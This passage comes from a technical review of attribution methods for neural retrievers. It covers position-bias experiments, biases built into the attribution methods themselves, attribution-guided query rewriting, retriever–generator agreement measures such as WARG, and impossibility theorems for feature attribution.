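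One document's ratios show that the attribution is front-loaded, but not why. To find out, the user moves the same passage through the document and recomputes both the score and the attribution each time. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, used ten evenly spaced insertion points. With $l_d$ and $l_p$ as the lengths of the document and the passage, the points are

$$I_i = (i-1)\,\frac{l_d - l_p}{9}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,10$$

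For a 100-token passage in a 1,000-token document, they are 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.

Here is an invented example. A 200-token document begins with a 40-token passage that answers the query. The score is 0.60, and the passage's columns add up to 0.36. The passage therefore has 60% of the attribution but 20% of the tokens, a ratio of 3. The user then moves the passage to the end. Each cause on its own would give a different result:

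| Cause of the front-loaded heatmap | New score | Passage's new attribution | New share | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant content came first | 0.60 | 0.36 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Retriever favours early text | 0.50 | 0.26 | 52% | 2.6 |
| Method favours early tokens | 0.60 | 0.18 | 30% | 1.5 |

When the retriever causes the position effect, the passage's share falls only from 60% to 52%, because the total shrinks too, so the effect is clearer in the amounts than in the shares.

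Real results will often mix these patterns, but the scores can still be used to check the attributions. Deleting the passage leaves the same text in both versions, so the effect of deleting it differs between them by exactly the difference in their scores. If the score stays at 0.60 while the passage's attribution halves, the attribution has changed but the effect of deletion has not.

Before running the test, the user should check that the whole document fits within the retriever's input limit. Otherwise, the retriever may cut off the passage when it is moved to the end. The passage should also make sense anywhere in the document, without pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence.

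For a whole collection, shuffling is easier than moving one passage at a time. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) fitted each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings and used the weights to measure each sentence's importance. They then shuffled the sentences, so that people's tendency to put important content first could not explain any remaining position effect. Earlier sentences still got larger weights, though the correlation between position and weight was weak, between −0.08 and −0.13 depending on how the models encode position.

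Shuffling can't rule out a position bias in the attribution method, though. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, moved the same words through ten positions in four decoder language models and recorded the share of attribution at each position. The profiles were almost identical for ordinary and scrambled texts, with correlations above 0.99. Rahimi and colleagues take this as evidence that the profiles come from the model, but a fixed bias in the attribution method would produce equally stable profiles, because they used the same method for every text.

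### When the attribution method favours a position

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences in text classifiers. They built three artificial datasets of 20-token texts. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops at random, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put a set of distinct punctuation marks in random order. The labels were also random, so neither a token nor its position could help predict them.

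The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, with ten random seeds each. The classifiers performed at chance, as intended. For 1,000 test texts per dataset, the researchers then used each of six attribution methods to pick the most important token.

The study compares the distributions of these picks using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It makes three comparisons:

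- *Bias-cons* compares runs of the same model with different seeds.
- *Bias-agg* compares a method's picks over all ten runs with an even spread.
- *Bias-attr* compares a method's picks with those of the other five methods.

For scale, a method that picked the first of 20 tokens half the time and spread its other picks evenly would have a Bias-agg of about 0.45. These are the values for position:

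| Method | BERT, words | BERT, two marks | BERT, distinct marks | ModernBERT, words | ModernBERT, two marks | ModernBERT, distinct marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
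| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six columns. At its most extreme (0.66), it mostly picked tokens at the very start. It also differed most from the other methods in five of six cases. The method in the last row is the closest to the integrated gradients formula given earlier. In every column, it had a stronger position preference than the version without multiplication by the input.

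Kamp and colleagues measured lexical preferences in the same way, using token types instead of positions. ModernBERT had the weaker position preference in 13 of 18 comparisons, but BERT had the weaker lexical preference in 15 of 18. With distinct punctuation marks, the plain gradient on ModernBERT scored 0.05 for position preference and 0.56 for lexical preference, so a method with little position preference can still favour certain tokens.

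The researchers attribute the position preferences to the methods, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. A classifier trained on random labels can still respond more to some positions than to others, and a method that shows this would be correct. The disagreement between methods about the same model is better evidence for their claim. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, so these removal tests did not reveal the plain gradient's preference.

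The preferred position isn't always the start. In a follow-up, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise statements about causes, using every order of three sentences. The classifiers worked almost perfectly, and BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence.

Many retrievers start from encoders like these, so the results are a good reason to also distrust gradient size as a measure of position effects in retrievers. The exact numbers probably don't carry over, because a retriever's score depends on two texts, its documents are usually much longer than 20 tokens, and it has learned a real task. A user can still apply the same design by giving the retriever documents made of randomly ordered words, averaging the attributions at each position, and comparing them with the change in score when the word there is replaced.

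*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) made a similar comparison for decoder language models answering questions. The effect of replacing a token barely depended on its position. But attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts with Qwen3 models. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices through the layers, also favoured early tokens.

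The reason is that information in a decoder only moves forward, so an early token has more routes to the end. From position $s$ to the last position $t$ in a model with $L$ layers, there are

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

routes. With 28 layers, that is 28 routes from the token just before the last one and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Methods that add up all the routes therefore tend to favour early tokens. A decoder-based retriever that pools by the last token has the same layout, so the same warning should apply, although Jin and colleagues did not test retrievers. DecompX also adds up routes, but it keeps the direction of each vector, so contributions can cancel out.

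Some of the position bias that rollout shows is real. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that a refined rollout, averaged over a corpus, closely matches token influence measured by gradients and by blanking tokens out. Both results can be right if models prefer some positions on average but a particular token's influence depends mostly on its content. Subtracting the average profile from a heatmap to correct it could therefore remove part of the retriever's own preference.

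### Evidence from retrievers

Retrievers' preference for information early in a document is well established. Coelho and colleagues moved the relevant passage within the documents for 1,130 web queries. Retrieval improved when they moved it to the start and got worse when they moved it anywhere else. Fayyaz and colleagues later found lower scores in their controlled pairs when the evidence came late in the document.

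Coelho and colleagues also traced when the preference appeared in a retriever they trained from T5, a Google language model. The model showed no sign of it after ordinary language-model training. It appeared during contrastive pre-training, in which the model learns to give similar embeddings to two random excerpts from the same document. It grew stronger with fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a dataset in which half of the relevant passages start within the first 746 characters of the document.

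Moving text can make a document unnatural. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* avoids this by leaving the documents unchanged and grouping real questions by where the answer occurs. As *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) reports, the NDCG@10 scores, out of 100, were as follows:

| Ranker | Type | Answer in first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword matching | 76.6 | 79.5 |
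| text-embedding-3-large | Dense | 85.2 | 71.1 |
| BGE-M3, single vector | Dense | 84.5 | 74.6 |
| BGE-M3, token vectors | ColBERT-style | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| BGE reranker v2-M3 | Cross-encoder | 93.5 | 94.5 |

BM25 ignores word order, so its results are a useful control. If questions with late answers were harder in general, BM25 should have done worse on them too, but it did slightly better. The cross-encoder didn't do much worse on them either, probably because it can use the query to find the answer anywhere in the document, while a dense retriever has to compress the document into an embedding before it has the query.

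The two versions of BGE-M3 share a base model, but the single-vector version lost 9.9 points and the token-vector version lost 3.5. This suggests that the token vectors keep much of the information from late in the text, and that it is lost when the model reduces the text to one vector. Token-vector models can still show large drops, however. On longer web passages, ColBERTv2 fell from 88.7 when the evidence was in the first third to 64.3 when it was in the last. Some of that drop may come from truncation, since ColBERTv2 is built on BERT, which reads at most 512 tokens.

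Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, tested ten embedding models on documents of different lengths. They measured sensitivity with the Position Sensitivity Index:

$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(\mathbf{s})}{\max(\mathbf{s})}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ contains the average NDCG@10 for each position of the evidence. If a retriever scores 0.8 at its best position and 0.6 at its worst, its PSI is 0.25. The average PSI rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for the longest, at up to 2,048 tokens.

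They also computed gradients for two of the models, using 3,131 query–document pairs with the evidence near the middle, so relevant content at the start could not explain large gradients there. The gradients were largest at the very beginning for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and rose towards the end for NV-Embed-v2. Each profile agrees with the positions where that model retrieved best.

The measure was the length of the gradient, which is similar to the plain gradient that did badly in Kamp and colleagues' tests. But a fixed bias towards certain positions in the method would have shifted both profiles the same way, so the contrast between them probably reflects a real difference between the models. That difference could be in how gradients pass through the two architectures rather than in which positions the retrievers weight most heavily. Zeng and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

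### Training data or architecture

Architecture is a plausible cause of the early preference. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied their order. In both models they tested, the document's embedding was closest to whichever article came first. In one, mGTE, the special token used for pooling also attended most to early text. Spreading that token's attention more evenly, without retraining, made later articles easier to find.

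This shows that attention contributes to the effect, but training could have produced the attention pattern. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between PSI and model size, pooling or attention type across their ten models. For the longest documents, llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a PSI of 0.22 and NV-Embed-v2 had 0.81, although both use bidirectional attention and a form of average pooling.

Yu and colleagues tested the role of training data directly. They started with four encoders and four decoders that were pretrained but not yet trained for retrieval, and that represented position in different ways. They used a language model to write queries about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles. They kept a query only if three cross-encoders all rated the intended third of the article as clearly the best match.

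They then trained each model four times, on queries about beginnings only, middles only, ends only, or an equal mix. Each training set had about 40,940 examples and the same distribution of document lengths. This gave 32 retrievers, with the following PSI values on questions grouped by answer position:

| Base model | Beginnings | Middles | Ends | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
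| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

All eight models learned to favour the part of the document that their training queries were about. When the answer was in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B had an NDCG@10 of 0.672 after training on queries about beginnings and 0.415 after training on queries about ends. When the answer came after 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702.

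The equal mix gave the lowest PSI for every model. The reported reduction of 56–87% is relative to the worst of the three skewed versions. The reductions in the table are 52–86% relative to training on beginnings, which is closer to ordinary practice, so the choice of baseline hardly affects the result.

The researchers separated position from content by moving the same evidence segment to the beginning, middle or end of its document without changing the other segments. In two of the models, position accounted for 67–98% of the variation in average results after skewed training, but at most 2.1% after training on the equal mix.

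Architecture still matters, because a model must be able to detect position to learn a preference for it. When the researchers set BERT's position vectors to zero and retrained it, skewed data no longer produced a preference for the beginning or the end. TinyLlama-NoPE has no position vectors but still learned such preferences, probably because each token in a decoder can draw only on earlier ones. Some older tendencies also survived training. In a separate test of query–document similarity, GPT-2 gave its highest scores to evidence at the very end, even after training on data with evidence at the beginning.

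Yu and colleagues conclude that the training data is a major and controllable cause of position effects, but not the only one. The experiment supports this well for models of up to 1.1 billion parameters trained on synthetic queries. It doesn't show how much of a particular commercial retriever's position preference comes from its training data.

Balanced training lowers retrieval scores on datasets where the evidence tends to come first. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with this pattern, the average NDCG@10 was 0.491 after training on beginnings and 0.357 after training on the equal mix. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the equal mix scored higher, at 0.393 compared with 0.351. A good score on a standard benchmark may therefore partly reflect a preference for early text.

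### What attribution could have shown alone

Most of these conclusions needed more than a heatmap:

| Conclusion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Attribution is concentrated at the start of a document | Attribution alone |
| Early relevant content doesn't explain the concentration | Attribution on moved or shuffled text, or on documents with the evidence elsewhere |
| The retriever scores the same passage lower when it comes later | Scores for moved text, without any attribution |
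| The attribution method exaggerates early tokens | Attribution compared with the effects of changing the text |
| Training data determines which position a retriever favours | Retraining on controlled data |
| The preference depends on a signal for position | Retraining without that signal |

Yu and colleagues' attribution results show why retraining was necessary. They removed one third of a document at a time and measured how far the embedding moved. For Qwen3-0.6B before retrieval training, removing the beginning moved the embedding by 0.014 and removing the end moved it by 0.102. After training on beginnings, the figures were 0.257 and 0.029. Someone with only the finished retriever could have measured the second pair of figures but would not have known that the model started with the opposite preference.

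If moving text reveals a position effect, attribution can still add detail. For example, if a passage's score falls by 0.10 when it moves to the end, the attribution matrix may show whether every query word lost part of its match or only one did.

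## Using attributions to rewrite queries and compare retrievers

A program can use attributions to reword a query, and researchers can use them to compare two versions of a retriever, or to compare a retriever with the language model that reads its results. Each use needs a control, because the outcome may look good for reasons unrelated to the attributions.

### Rewriting a query

Garouani and Mothe, in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, begin with an ordinary search. They apply integrated gradients to the query for each of the five top-ranked documents and average the results:

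$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{top 5}} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(s(q,d)\big)$$

If the score is a dot product, this equals the attribution for the query's score against the average of the five document embeddings, so one run per query is enough. The method normalises the attributions within each query and passes them, with the query, to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Its instructions are to keep or emphasise tokens with high scores, clarify those with low or negative scores, and avoid adding new concepts. The same retriever searches again with the rewritten query.

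In the query "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" had an attribution of 0.648, "chicken" had 0.217, and every other word had less than 0.02. Given these attributions, the language model rewrote the query as "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?" Without them, it only shortened the query to "What is in chicken nuggets?"

The tests covered medical (NFCorpus), financial (FiQA) and scientific (SciFact) collections, with 300 to 648 queries each. One retriever was TCT-ColBERT, which the researchers first fine-tuned on these datasets. The other was SPLADE, which represents a text by weights on vocabulary words instead of a dense vector. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

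| Retriever | Dataset | Original query | Top tokens only | Rewritten without attributions | Rewritten with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE | NFCorpus | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| SPLADE | FiQA | 0.341 | 0.244 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| SPLADE | SciFact | 0.677 | 0.309 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| TCT-ColBERT | NFCorpus | 0.390 | 0.228 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
| TCT-ColBERT | FiQA | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.324 | 0.366 |
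| TCT-ColBERT | SciFact | 0.577 | 0.066 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

Garouani and Mothe report gains over the original query of up to 9% for SPLADE and 10% for TCT-ColBERT. The 10% is probably a mistake, because the published NDCG values for the original SciFact queries with TCT-ColBERT are identical to the mean average precision values at all five cut-offs. Mean average precision rises by only 2.6%, from 0.577 to 0.592. In the remaining five rows, the change in NDCG ranges from a loss of 1.2% to a gain of 8.7%. They call the improvements consistent and significant but report no significance test, and a 1% gain on a few hundred queries could easily be chance.

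### Did the attributions matter?

The relevant comparison is with unguided rewriting, where the gains are larger, at up to 22%. But unguided rewriting is a weak baseline, because it gave worse results than the original query in every row except the doubtful one.

*A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) provides better baselines, testing ten rewriting methods that don't use attributions. With SPLADE, the original queries averaged 0.539 over nine collections, against 0.521 for the best rewriting method. On SciFact, however, a method that only adds keywords raised SPLADE's score by 3.4%, slightly more than the 2.8% in the table above. With the dense retriever BGE on FiQA, the best method raised the score by 5.7%. These results used GPT-4.1, a much stronger language model than Mistral-7B, so the percentages aren't directly comparable,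 but they show that gains of this size don't require attributions.

Even the advantage over unguided rewriting has a simpler possible explanation. In the chicken nuggets example, the attributions mostly separate rare words from common ones, and any list of word frequencies could do that. Three further runs with the same prompt would show whether the retriever's own attributions helped:

| Numbers given to the language model | What it would mean if they worked equally well |
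|---|---|
| The same attributions, shuffled among the query's tokens | It doesn't matter which token has which number |
| The rarity of each word in the collection | The attributions add nothing to word frequency |
| Attributions from a different retriever | The rewriting isn't adapted to this retriever |

Garouani and Mothe ran none of these. In their introduction, they describe attribution-based token selection as more effective than state-of-the-art strategies, but their experiments don't test any other way of selecting tokens.

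Their second ablation searched with only the tokens whose attributions were above the query's average. Retrieval was very poor, and worst on SciFact with TCT-ColBERT, where NDCG fell to 0.066. They conclude that tokens with low attributions supply important context. That is plausible, but the attributions could also have missed important words, or the selection could have broken scientific terms into useless fragments. Searching with the same number of random tokens would at least show whether the selected ones were better than chance.

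### Trusting the documents that a bad query found

The method is meant for queries that retrieve the wrong documents, but it computes the attributions from the documents those queries retrieved, which makes this step circular.

Suppose someone searches for "jaguar speed", meaning the animal, and the top five documents are about cars. Both words match these documents well and get high attributions, so the language model has instructions to preserve them. The word "jaguar" is ambiguous and most needs clarifying, but its attribution makes it look helpful. The prompt makes this worse by describing a high attribution as a "positive contribution to retrieval effectiveness". Integrated gradients measure a contribution to the score, which can also be high for a wrong document.

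Pseudo-relevance feedback, an older technique that adds material from the top-ranked documents to the query, has the same weakness. In *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, Jedidi (2026) measured its effect on a fine-tuned Contriever across 13 collections. Without feedback, the average NDCG@20 was 40.4 out of 100. Moving each query's embedding towards the average of its top eight documents lowered this to 36.7. When a language model judged the top ten documents and only those with the best rating were used for feedback, the average was 42.5.

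Attribution-guided rewriting is probably less vulnerable, because it takes only numbers from the documents and no words. Still, it could use the same filter at the cost of five relevance judgements per query. If some of the documents are relevant and others aren't, the user can also subtract one average from the other:

$$\alpha_i^{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{d\in R}\mathrm{IG}_i\big(s(q,d)\big) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{d\in N}\mathrm{IG}_i\big(s(q,d)\big)$$

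where $R$ contains the relevant documents and $N$ the others. If one of the five documents were about the animal, "jaguar" and "speed" would probably both have differences near zero, which would correctly show that neither word separates the animal from the car.

Average scores can hide the queries that such methods harm. Liang, McDonald and Ounis (2026), in *Explaining When PRF Fails*, mixed the results ColBERT returned with and without feedback for 43 web queries and recorded which documents 54 people found useful. Feedback helped 9 queries and hurt 11, with no clear preference for the other 23. Turning it off for the 11 raised user engagement by 68.5%, almost twice the gain from using it only for the 9. Garouani and Mothe report only averages, so we don't know how many queries their rewriting made worse.

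### Comparing a retriever before and after adaptation

Yüksel and Kamps used attributions to study what a retriever learns when it is adapted to a new subject. They compared a DistilBERT retriever trained on MS MARCO with two adapted versions, one for finance (FiQA) and one for biomedical research (TREC-COVID). The adaptation method, GPL, generates artificial queries for the new documents and trains the retriever on relevance ratings from a cross-encoder. Adaptation raised NDCG@10 from 0.267 to 0.368 on FiQA and from 0.651 to 0.716 on TREC-COVID.

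They conclude from one-sided attributions, with padding as the reference, that the adapted retrievers focus more on their subject's vocabulary. In the financial example, the words with the largest positive total attributions over the top 25 documents included "is" and "french" before adaptation, and "hedge" and "gold" afterwards. In the biomedical example, "corona" and "consequences" gained attribution in the document.

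These examples come from one random query per dataset, and some of the changes go the other way. In the biomedical query, "complications" lost attribution and "what" gained it. In the financial query, "inflation" lost attribution and "best" gained it. The totals over 25 documents are also hard to compare because each retriever used its own top 25, so a word can gain attribution just because the adapted retriever found more documents that contain it. Scoring the same documents with both retrievers would remove this effect.

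The only comparison across many queries concerns titles. For each of the 50 TREC-COVID queries, the researchers added up the attributions of the title words in one random relevant document. The totals were negative for the original retriever and positive for the adapted one. A likely reason is that the adaptation put each title at the start of its document, while MS MARCO has no titles. But the adapted retriever may have learned to favour either titles or the beginning of a document. The totals also depend on how each retriever scores the padding reference, which adaptation may have changed. Comparing how much each retriever's score drops when the title is removed or moved to the end would test these explanations.

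The retriever adapted to biomedicine would be a good control for the vocabulary claim. If "hedge" and "gold" in financial documents also receive more attribution with this retriever than with the original, the change comes from further training in general, not from learning about finance. If the increase appears only with the financial retriever, the next step is to replace "hedge" with a synonym and see whether that retriever's score drops more than the original's.

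Yüksel and Kamps describe the study as initial experiments to show that such analysis is viable. They say they used a small sample of queries because no standard quantitative evaluation exists. The study measured the retrieval gains, but the title result is suggestive and the word lists are illustrations.

### Comparing the retriever with the language model

In retrieval-augmented generation, the language model may rely on different documents from those the retriever ranked highest. Randl and colleagues measure this with a score called WARG. They estimate each document's influence on the generated answer with Shapley values, and count a document as used if its share of the positive influence is more than 1.5 times an equal share. With $h$ used documents and $\bar r$ as an average retrieval score,

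$$\text{WARG} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{used}} - \bar r_{\text{unused}}}{\bar r_{\text{top }h} - \bar r_{\text{rest}}}$$

If five documents have retrieval scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, WARG is 1 when the language model uses the first two, 0.67 when it uses the first and third, and −1 when it uses the last two.

For this measure, Randl and colleagues add up the retriever's token attributions for each document. By completeness, the sum equals the retrieval score, so they could have used the score directly.

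The experiments paired two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, with three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B), which received ten documents per question. Depending on the combination and dataset, the retriever's top-ranked document was outside the language model's three most influential documents for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions. The language model's most influential document was outside the retriever's top three for 15.0% to 83.0% of questions.

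If the two rankings were unrelated, both figures would be 70%. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, the figures for Llama and Qwen were 72.0% to 83.0%, no better than chance. Gemma's were 31.5% to 41.5% with the same retrievers, so the retrievers alone can't explain the high figures for Llama and Qwen.

Disagreement also isn't always a fault. For a question about the screenwriter of the film *May*, most of the retrieved passages came from the same Wikipedia article, so it may hardly matter which one the language model used. For a question about the author of "And did those feet in ancient time", the model correctly named William Blake even though the documents were useless. Ranking documents by influence means little when the model answers from memory.

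Answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a WARG above 0.5 as a lower one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers. Individual cases can be misleading, though, as one wrong answer had a WARG of 1.000 and a correct one had 0.477.

Some of the agreement may come from the prompt, which lists the documents in rank order and describes them as ranked by relevance. A fairer test would shuffle the documents, remove that description, and compare each document's influence with its retriever score. To test whether WARG is useful, an operator could also choose between two retrievers using WARG, then using NDCG, and check whether the WARG choice gives more correct answers.

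A separate comparison of the two retrievers does use the token attributions. Nouns and proper nouns made up over 70% of the most highly attributed words for Arctic Embed 2 and about 50% for DRAGON. On PopQA, 99.1% of query words were in the top half of document tokens by attribution for DRAGON, but only 29.7% were for Arctic Embed 2. Randl and colleagues conclude that both retrievers still rely strongly on keyword overlap. The 29.7% figure hardly supports this, since a word that occurs once in a document has a 50% chance of being in the top half of a random ordering. Both figures would also have to be checked with the synonym tests described earlier.

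### Useful is not the same as faithful

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a specified set of changes within some tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for such changes. If search results improve after queries are rewritten using attributions, this shows that the whole procedure works, including the language model and the prompt, but it doesn't test either condition.

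A gain from rewriting queries is weaker evidence that attributions are faithful the more likely unfaithful attributions are to produce the same gain. Suppose we initially consider it equally likely that the attributions are faithful or that they merely track rare words. If rewriting would improve results 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, an improvement raises the probability of faithfulness only from 50% to 57%. If the attributions would beat word rarity in a direct comparison 50% of the time when faithful and 10% when not, beating it would raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

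Similar gains can also have different causes. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, simple rewording lowered the measured bias by adding noise to the scores, while methods that write a hypothetical answer lowered it by weakening the link between the scores and the features behind the bias.

Faithful attributions can also be useless. In the "jaguar" example, they may show exactly what the retriever responded to and still lead to a bad rewrite. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of image classifiers, faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much attributions helped people, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. However, the study used only one measure of faithfulness, based on deletion, and a language model rewriting queries may use attributions differently from a person looking at images.

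Garouani and Mothe could test faithfulness directly on the same queries by replacing each query token in turn, recording how much the five documents' scores change on average, and comparing these changes with the attributions. This would take only ten more encodings for a ten-token query.

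## What attributions cannot show about how a retriever reasons

Suppose a query asks where the author of *Frankenstein* was born, and a dense retriever ranks a page about Mary Shelley's birth in London first. The attribution matrix has a strong cell for "Frankenstein" and "Shelley". The encoder may have learned to give these names similar vectors because they appear together in many texts, so the strong cell doesn't establish that the retriever identified the author and then searched for her birthplace.

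### Affecting the score, representing a fact and using it

Someone could make three claims about this result: that the word "Frankenstein" affected the score, that the retriever represents the fact that Shelley wrote the book, and that it used this fact as a step towards her birthplace.

To test whether "Frankenstein" affected the score, it is enough to replace the word and score the page again, with the usual controls for removal tests.

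Researchers often test whether a model represents a fact by training a probe, a simple model that tries to read the fact from the larger model's internal vectors. Here a probe could learn to map the vectors of phrases like "the author of *Frankenstein*" to the vectors of authors' names. It would have to find the right author for books outside its training data, since otherwise it may only have memorised the answers. It should also give a different result for "the monster in *Frankenstein*", or it may detect only that the book's title and the author's name go together.

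A successful probe still doesn't show that the retriever used the fact. Suppose two documents that differ in one fact have the embeddings (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3). A probe can read the fact perfectly from the second coordinate. But if the query embedding is (1, 0), both documents score 0.8, and the fact has no effect. To show that the retriever used the fact, a researcher has to change the fact's internal representation and find that the scores change as the inference predicts. For example, if the researcher changed the query's internal vectors to represent Bram Stoker, who wrote *Dracula*, instead of Shelley, the London page should score lower and a page about Stoker's birth in Dublin should score higher.

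A dense retriever encodes the query and the document separately, so any such inference must happen either in the query encoder, without the document, or in the document encoder, without the query.

### Equal attributions from different computations

Two encoders can compute different things and still get identical attributions. Take a document of two tokens, each represented by a single number, and fix the query's embedding at 1, so that the score equals the document's embedding. One encoder multiplies the inputs and the other takes half the sum of their squares:

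$$e_A = x_1x_2, \qquad e_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

The input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). On the straight path from the reference to the input, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal α, which runs from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$ for the first encoder and $x_1$ for the second, so both slopes equal α. The average of α over the path is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives each token 0.5 in both encoders.

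| | Product | Half the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Score after removing one token | 0 | 0.5 |

One encoder uses a product that requires both tokens, like a retriever that matches "hot dog" only as a phrase. The other adds two separate contributions. Using more integration steps or switching to Shapley values wouldn't reveal this difference. A query–document matrix wouldn't either, because the difference lies in how two words of the same document interact, and the matrix has no cell for such a pair. Combining "author" with "Frankenstein" inside a query would be the same kind of interaction.

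Removing a token distinguishes these two encoders, but no test on texts alone can distinguish every pair of computations. The product can also be written as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\big]$$

One network could multiply two inputs directly, while another squares their sum and their difference, subtracts the second square from the first, and divides by four. Both would give every possible text the same score through different steps, so a claim about the steps requires access to the inside of the model.

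### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The two encoders in the example were chosen to make their attributions coincide, but the problem is general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, a complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Linearity means, roughly, that when a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

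The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose the score is 0 at the reference value of 0 and 0.5 at the actual value of 1. By completeness, the attribution is 0.5, whatever the model does elsewhere. Beyond 1, the score keeps rising in one model and starts to fall in another. Someone who has only the attribution sees the same number in both cases and has to guess. If they guess "rise" with probability $p$, they are right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who flipped a coin. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since in a model that adds up one function per input, each attribution depends only on the values of that input's function at the reference and actual inputs.

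The test for literal matching had the same problem, because the matrix for "cheap airfare" was identical whether or not "budget" would have scored as well as "cheap". The theorem also applies to the column totals of an integrated-Jacobian matrix when the reference embeddings are zero, because those totals are ordinary integrated gradients.

The result concerns what can happen within a class of models, so it doesn't show that the attributions for a particular retriever are useless. Several kinds of inference also remain possible. In a linear model, the attribution and the distance from the reference give the slope, which is the same everywhere. Gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes, although replacing a word is rarely a small change. Anyone who can run the model can also make the change and measure its effect. Bilodeau and colleagues favour this approach once the user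 has a definite question. It suits retrievers particularly well because scoring an altered document takes one encoding, while computing a pair matrix can take tens of thousands of backward passes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related result about rankings, with 305 theorems checked in the proof language Lean. When features are collinear (they rise and fall together), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, and the order of a collinear pair is effectively a coin flip. The nearest equivalent in text is a pair like "Puerto" and "Rico", which seldom occur apart. It's safer to make a claim about the whole name than about which word mattered more.

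### Whether several imperfect methods add up

Opitz and colleagues cite these theorems but still recommend treating imperfect methods as independent pieces of evidence. For example, they cite an attribution study, a ranking benchmark and a study of synthetic sentences as evidence for the hypothesis that similarity models don't take enough account of negation.

How much a second attribution method helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, and the first method's result is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. That result raises the probability to 75%. An independent result of the same strength from the second method raises it to 90%. If the second method would have agreed with the first whether or not the hypothesis was true, the probability stays at 75%.

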